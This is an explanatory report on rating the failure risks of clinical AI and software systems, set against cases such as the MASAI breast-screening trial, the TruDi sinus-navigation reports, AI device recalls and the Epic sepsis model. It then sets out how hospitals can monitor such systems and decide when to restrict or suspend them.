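2. **Frequency:** How often could the failure plausibly occur? Use the upper limit from testing, because even 30 operations without a failure can't rule out a rate of 9.5%.
3. **Detectability:** What share of these failures do ordinary users catch in a realistic test?
4. **Time to recover:** How long is there between the first sign of trouble and permanent harm, and how long does a person need to respond?
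5. **Spread:** How many patients could the same fault affect before someone stops it?

Spread deserves its own rating because one software fault can affect many patients at once. A surgeon who misreads a duct injures one patient, but if 200 hospitals each do two gallbladder operations a day and install the same faulty update overnight, the fault will affect 400 operations by the next evening.

The first four ratings give a rough estimate of the harm that gets past the users. If *f* is the rate of a severe failure and *d* is the share that people catch in time, then

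rate of uncaught failures = *f*(1 − *d*)

If the machine fails 10 times per 1,000 operations and users catch 70% of those failures in time, three per 1,000 get through. The committee should compare this rate with how often the same harm occurs without the machine. It needs to rate the human's failures too, or it will hold the machine to a standard that people don't meet either.

The committee can then decide how much authority to give the machine for each step and each kind of patient. If a severe failure could reach patients more often than it does now, the machine shouldn't control that step, even if its average results are good. If the failure affects a recognisable group, a person can treat that group and the machine can treat everyone else. If people can catch the failure but need time to think, the machine should propose an action and wait. If the fault could spread quickly, the hospital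 should start with a few operating theatres.

The list also needs an entry for failures that nobody has thought of, with an upper limit on how often they could occur, based on the number of comparable cases in testing. For a new surgical robot, that entry may restrict its authority more than any named failure. Two committees could reasonably rate the same failure differently, but they could see where they disagreed.

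### A reminder, an overlay and a clip

The table rates one important failure of each of three systems. The reminder is the alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital that stopped working when a drug's code changed. The overlay is a learned system that shows a surgeon where to cut. The robot, like SRT-H, has learned to clip the cystic duct.

| | Yearly thyroid test reminder | Learned overlay | Learned robot step |
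|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The reminder stops for patients who have recently started the drug | It marks the common bile duct as safe to cut | It puts a clip neatly across the common bile duct |
| Severity | Thyroid disease goes untreated for a time | Serious injury, possibly years of repairs | Blocked bile duct; worse if someone then cuts it |
| Frequency | Rare, but lasts until someone repairs the rule | Unknown until the maker tests it on difficult anatomy | Unknown; eight pig specimens can't rule out a rate of 31% |
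| Detectability | Very poor, because doctors see nothing | Poor; surgeons rejected only about 39% of wrong suggestions on still images | Probably poor, because the movement looks normal |
| Time to recover | Usually weeks or months | Until the surgeon cuts | Short for the clip; none once someone has cut the duct |
| Spread | Every new patient on the drug | Could be wide after an update or a change of camera | Could be wide if many robots run the same version |
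| Reasonable authority | Send reminders without approval | Prompt a second look, but never approve a cut | Clip specimens in research; no independent use on patients |

The reminder has the worst ratings for detectability and perhaps for spread, yet it can safely have a good deal of freedom. A needless reminder wastes a few seconds of a doctor's time, and if a reminder is missing, someone usually still has time to order the test before the patient is seriously harmed. The hospital still has to count how often the reminder fires, and doctors shouldn't take the absence of a reminder as proof that a patient needs no test. The same rule should have much less freedom if it controls a drug that could kill within an hour.

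Whether the surgeon sees the overlay before or after choosing a duct matters. Suppose a surgeon working alone chooses the wrong duct in 4 of 1,000 operations, and the overlay marks the wrong duct in 20 of them. If she sees the overlay first and accepts wrong suggestions as often as the surgeons in the experiment did, she could accept about 12, three times her own number of errors. She might have made some of the same errors without the overlay, and she might notice others before cutting, but the overlay could easily do more harm than good.

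Now suppose that she marks the duct before the overlay appears, and that the overlay differs from her mark in three of the four operations in which she is wrong. It also differs in about 20 operations in which she is right. If she X-rays the ducts or calls a colleague whenever the overlay differs from her mark, she does so about 23 times and can prevent up to three injuries. The overlay is no more accurate than before, but its errors now mostly delay the operation. This works only if she takes each difference seriously and doesn't skip the critical view when the overlay matches her mark.

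The committee should decide separately how far to trust the robot with clipping and with cutting. A surgeon can sometimes remove a misplaced clip before it does lasting damage, but she can't undo a cut. If later tests justify a trial in patients, the robot could place the clip and then stop until a person had confirmed which duct it was on. That confirmation should come from an X-ray of the ducts or a second surgeon, because the first surgeon may have told the robot to clip that duct and would probably approve her own mistake.

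The robot's other failures need their own ratings, because a single success rate doesn't show how serious each one is. A robot that closed the clip on nothing in one operation in 20 could still be safer than one that clipped the wrong duct in one operation in 200, since the surgeon would probably see the miss and try again.

### Trust from an outcome trial

A hospital can also trust a system because patients did well in a randomised trial. Nobody has to list the system's failures for this, since the trial's results reflect the effects of both foreseen and unforeseen failures, including mistakes people make when using the system.

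The largest example here is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the others, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

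*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect but doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
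| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by 20% or more. It narrowly met that standard, and radiologists had less reading to do.

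The improvement in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds, so it can also rise if screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm. The gain was in invasive cancers, not in the earliest kind, which is confined to the milk ducts. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

MASAI is much better evidence than a test on old images, because radiologists used the AI in ordinary screening and the researchers then followed the women for two years. It supports letting the AI do what it did in the trial, which was to decide whether one radiologist or two should read a mammogram. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't justify letting the AI clear any of them alone.

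An average can also hide a group that did worse. Suppose AI doubled the rate of interval cancers, from 1.76 to 3.52 per 1,000, in 5% of women. The overall rate would still be 1.55 if the rate among the others fell to about 1.45. In a trial of this size, about 2,650 women in the harmed group would be screened with AI, and they would have roughly nine interval cancers instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, which is reassuring about those groups but provides little evidence about groups nobody examined, such as women whose images came from one unusual machine.

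The trial also took place in one country, and a hospital elsewhere may have different equipment, patients and radiologists. If the maker has replaced the software since 2022, the hospital needs evidence that the new version behaves like the one in the trial.

Such trials of surgical robots will be difficult to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bile duct injuries from 3 to 6 per 1,000, researchers would need about 7,800 patients in each group. They couldn't ethically enrol that many people based on results from eight pig specimens. They would first need smaller studies to justify a large trial, and the committees that approve those studies will have little evidence to consider except the known failures and what people can do to catch them.

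## How to watch a system in use and withdraw trust

A committee approves a system after tests on a limited number of patients, usually with one software version and a few cameras. Later experience can justify giving the system more authority or taking some away, but only if the hospital has kept the right records. These records are hard to rebuild afterwards, and without them, alerts have stopped firing for years before anyone noticed.

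### What to record from the first day

| Record | Faults it can reveal in written rules | Faults it can reveal in learned parts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases in which the system ran, and number of warnings | A warning that has stopped, or that fires for everyone | A change in the cases it meets, such as a jump in warnings after the hospital buys new cameras |
| Overrides, with the user's reason | A condition that is too broad or out of date | A kind of patient for whom the suggestions are often wrong |
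| Inputs, including missing ones | A changed code or unit, a blank field, a failed sensor | Unfamiliar images, or a different mix of patients |
| What happened to the patient | A rule that does harm while working as written | Confident errors that nobody noticed at the time |
| Versions of the software and of connected equipment | An edit that broke another rule | A retrained model that makes errors on different patients |
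| A sample of cases in which the system stayed silent | Patients whom the rule leaves out | Dangerous moments that the model misses |

Overrides are harder to interpret than the other records. If surgeons reject almost none of the system's suggestions, the system may be very good, or the surgeons may have stopped checking it. Someone has to review a few of the accepted suggestions to find out which.

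Engineers can replay the saved inputs from a failed case on the old and new software, which is often the quickest way to learn whether an update caused the failure. Replay works well for a warning system, but a robot needs a closed-loop test, in which its actions affect the inputs it receives next.

Hospitals are most likely to neglect the cases in which the alarm stays silent, since nothing prompts anyone to look at them. Suppose the duct alarm runs in 1,000 operations, sounds in 100 and is right in 30 of those. Reviewers then watch a random 100 of the 900 silent operations and find two in which the surgeon clipped too early. That suggests the alarm missed about 18 such moments in all 900 and caught about 30 of 48, or 63%. The estimate is rough, because finding two in 100 is compatible with anything from two to 63 misses in the 900. A hospital that reviewed only the alarms would find the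 70 false ones but none of the misses.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows the surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in TruDi's first three years or so on the market. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

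According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

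Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and any injury. It added that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi when something went wrong.

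The number of reports rose from under three a year to about 25, but the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* says such reports alone can't establish how often an event happens or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the database doesn't record how often people use a device. The FDA may also receive several reports of one incident.

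Whether the rate of reports rose depends on how many operations used TruDi, and that information is missing. As an invented example, suppose surgeons used it in 4,000 operations before the change, which gives two reports per 1,000. If they used it in 50,000 afterwards, 100 reports also make two per 1,000, so the rate is unchanged. If they used it in only 8,000, the rate is 12.5 per 1,000, about six times as high. Even then, part of the increase could come from a greater readiness to report. By MedDeviceGuide's (2026) own count of FDA data, reports about all medical devices grew by 84% between 2020 and 2025.

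An investigation can also confirm fewer failures than were reported. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that its device had missed one abnormal event, and attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed. But this was the manufacturer's own review, and the company declined to explain every incident fully.

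### What else changed in TruDi

The system locates the instrument by magnetic tracking, not with its learned features. According to the clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, a pad creates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the location from that current. Acclarent (2021) named two learned features in its announcement, TruSeg and TruPath. As Surgical Robotics Technology describes them, TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on a scan, so that the system can warn a surgeon who comes near one, and TruPath plots the shortest valid path to a target.

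When the screen shows an instrument's tip in the wrong position, the first thing to suspect is the tracking, or the step that lines up the scan with the patient's head. But if the AI, TruSeg, drew the edge of an artery in the wrong place, a surgeon could misjudge the distance to it even when the screen showed the tip exactly where it was.

Acclarent and Integra also made other changes after 2021. The FDA cleared a shaver blade for use with TruDi in July 2022 (RegDataLab, *510(k) K221037*) and a third version of the whole system in July 2023. That version worked with more instruments and had a redesigned hub for connecting them. Acclarent submitted results from bench tests and simulated use, and the FDA required no clinical data.

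The clearest evidence of a fault is a recall from September 2023, when Acclarent told customers to stop using certain curettes (surgical scraping instruments) with TruDi until they had installed new software, because the screen could show the tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists cerebrospinal fluid leaks and skull base damage among the possible results, and gives the cause as a software design change, without mentioning machine learning. A second recall, in October 2025, concerned certain combinations of an adapter and a patient tracker that might not meet the specified accuracy, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026*. Faults like these could explain some of the reports without any contribution from the AI, although nobody has publicly matched them to particular injuries.

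The courts haven't settled the question either. The appeal judgment *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) ordered a trial court to refuse a petition by one of the stroke patients but expressed no view on what had injured her. Both lawsuits were continuing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

Hospitals could have answered much of this from their own records. For each operation, they would need the software version, the instrument, whether TruSeg and TruPath were on, and how far the displayed tip was from a bony landmark when the surgeon touched that landmark with the instrument. If the error was as large with the learned features off, those features did not cause it. To test whether they misled surgeons in some other way, hospitals could compare injuries and near misses per 1,000 operations with the features on and off. The operations would have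 to be of similar difficulty, because surgeons may switch the features on mainly in hard cases.

A hospital can act before the cause is proven. Checking the tip against a landmark before working near an artery takes little time, and several reports of wrong positions are reason enough to require it.

### What recalls can show

Recalls are better evidence than reports in one respect, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%), and 109 of the recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

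Seventy-nine of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. That 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and about 97% of the devices got through their first year without a recall. Some of the early bunching may come from the age of the devices, since one that the FDA cleared six months before the study ended could only have had an early recall.

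Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push companies to launch too soon. Large companies may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults, and this study can't separate these explanations.

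A later study gives less clear evidence on whether validation is linked to recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half more than 458 days after authorisation. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher risk of recall at any given time than devices with published studies. But the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are compatible with no difference.

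Neither study can show that a learned component caused a recall, because an AI device can also be recalled for a loose cable or a faulty battery. Neither can give an injury rate, and Lee, Kramer and colleagues left out software updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls. The studies are useful to hospitals for deciding when to monitor a device. A hospital should watch most closely during the first year, but 458 days is long enough that the hospital shouldn't relax when that year is over.

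### The Epic sepsis model and local checking

A hospital can also test how well a system works on its own patients. The best-known case involves a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic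 objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it.

The hospital had already switched the model off once, in April 2020, because it was producing spurious alerts as Covid filled the wards with feverish patients who didn't have bacterial sepsis. Across 24 American hospitals, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the pandemic. A daily count of alerts was enough to show that the mix of patients had changed.

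The same model did better in a randomised trial in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022). Doctors and pharmacists saw its warnings for half of the patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A poor result at one hospital therefore doesn't prove that a model is useless at another, where staff may act on its warnings differently.

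In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues examined the timing of the Michigan warnings. When they counted only predictions made before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. Much of its apparent skill had come from signs that a doctor already suspected the disease. A local test should count only predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, because later predictions may reflect what the staff already know.

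Those three evaluations concern the original model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was revising it, with a different definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to train it on their own records before use. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but two hospitals with "the Epic model" may now have different models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence for the other than it used to be. Each hospital's model needs to be tested separately, and again after every retraining.

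A hospital can do such a test for sepsis by running the model for some weeks without showing anyone the warnings, then checking them against which patients developed sepsis. With 100 sepsis cases, it would know the model's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, that takes about 1,400 stays. At a rate of four bile duct injuries per 1,000 operations, collecting 100 injuries would take 25,000 operations, so a hospital checking a surgical system has to count errors that reviewers can see on video instead.

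### What US and EU rules require

American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, normally within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. A wrong overlay that a surgeon spots in time may therefore never reach the FDA's database. The FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, points out that the database offers no way to report a model's gradual decline.

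A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make later and how it will test them. Changes within the plan need no new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A hospital should ask to see the plan and ask how it will learn of each update.

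Since May 2021, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device for as long as it is in use, and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal a slow decline in performance. The EU's AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, keep their logs for at least six months and suspend a system that appears dangerous. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

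Regulators may not be the first to notice a problem. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in the agency's main unit for assessing such software left or lost their jobs in early 2025. They also said that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The US health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

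### When to restrict or stop a system

A committee should set its triggers before the system goes into use. Afterwards, the people who chose it or paid for it will be inclined to explain bad results away. For some events, one occurrence should be enough to suspend the system until someone has investigated:

- the system directs a surgeon to the wrong structure and the patient is injured, or escapes injury only because someone stepped in;
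- the software or a connected device changes without the hospital's approval;
- an essential input is missing, or the number of warnings drops to zero;
- the manufacturer or the regulator announces a fault that could cause severe harm.

Whether another failure belongs on this list depends on its ratings for severity and recovery time in the previous section. A thyroid reminder that fires for the wrong patient does not belong on it, and the hospital can leave the reminder running while an analyst corrects the rule.

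Some errors are tolerable only when rare, so the decision to withdraw trust needs to depend on how many occur. Suppose a learned overlay marked the wrong duct in 2% of operations during testing, and a group of hospitals does 100 gallbladder operations a month. Waiting for injuries would be too slow. At three injuries per 1,000 operations, the group expects 3.6 a year. A limit of eight injuries a year would be reached by chance in only about 3% of years, but if the true injury rate doubled, the limit would still not be reached in 57% of years.

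Surgeons who took no part in the operations can check the recorded overlays each month. The binomial formula gives the chance of seeing a given number of errors, assuming that the operations are independent.

| Wrong overlays in 100 operations | Response | Chance per month if the error rate is still 2% | Chance per month if it has risen to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Review the cases within a week and look for something they share | 14% | 96% |
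| 6 or more | Stop showing the overlay | 1.5% | 82% |

If nothing has changed, the group will hold an unnecessary review about every seven months and stop the system unnecessarily about every five years. A smaller decline in performance takes longer to detect. At an error rate of 4%, the chance of six or more errors in a month is 21%, so the group would take about five months on average to stop the system. If that delay would allow too much harm, the group can lower the trigger for stopping to five errors, but it would then stop the system unnecessarily about every 20 months.

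The review at four errors may show that the group doesn't need to stop using the overlay entirely. If all four patients had badly inflamed gallbladders, the group can switch off the overlay for such patients and keep it for the rest. If all four operations used a new camera, the group can go back to the old one while the manufacturer investigates. Surgeons must still be able to do the whole operation without the overlay, or the group will hesitate to switch it off when it should.

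After a repair, engineers can first replay the failed cases on the new version. Passing them proves little, since the manufacturer may have tuned the software to those same recordings. The group can then run the overlay in 100 new operations without showing it to the surgeons, and return it to use if reviewers find no more than three errors. A system back to an error rate of 2% would pass this test 86% of the time, and one still at 8% would pass about 4% of the time.
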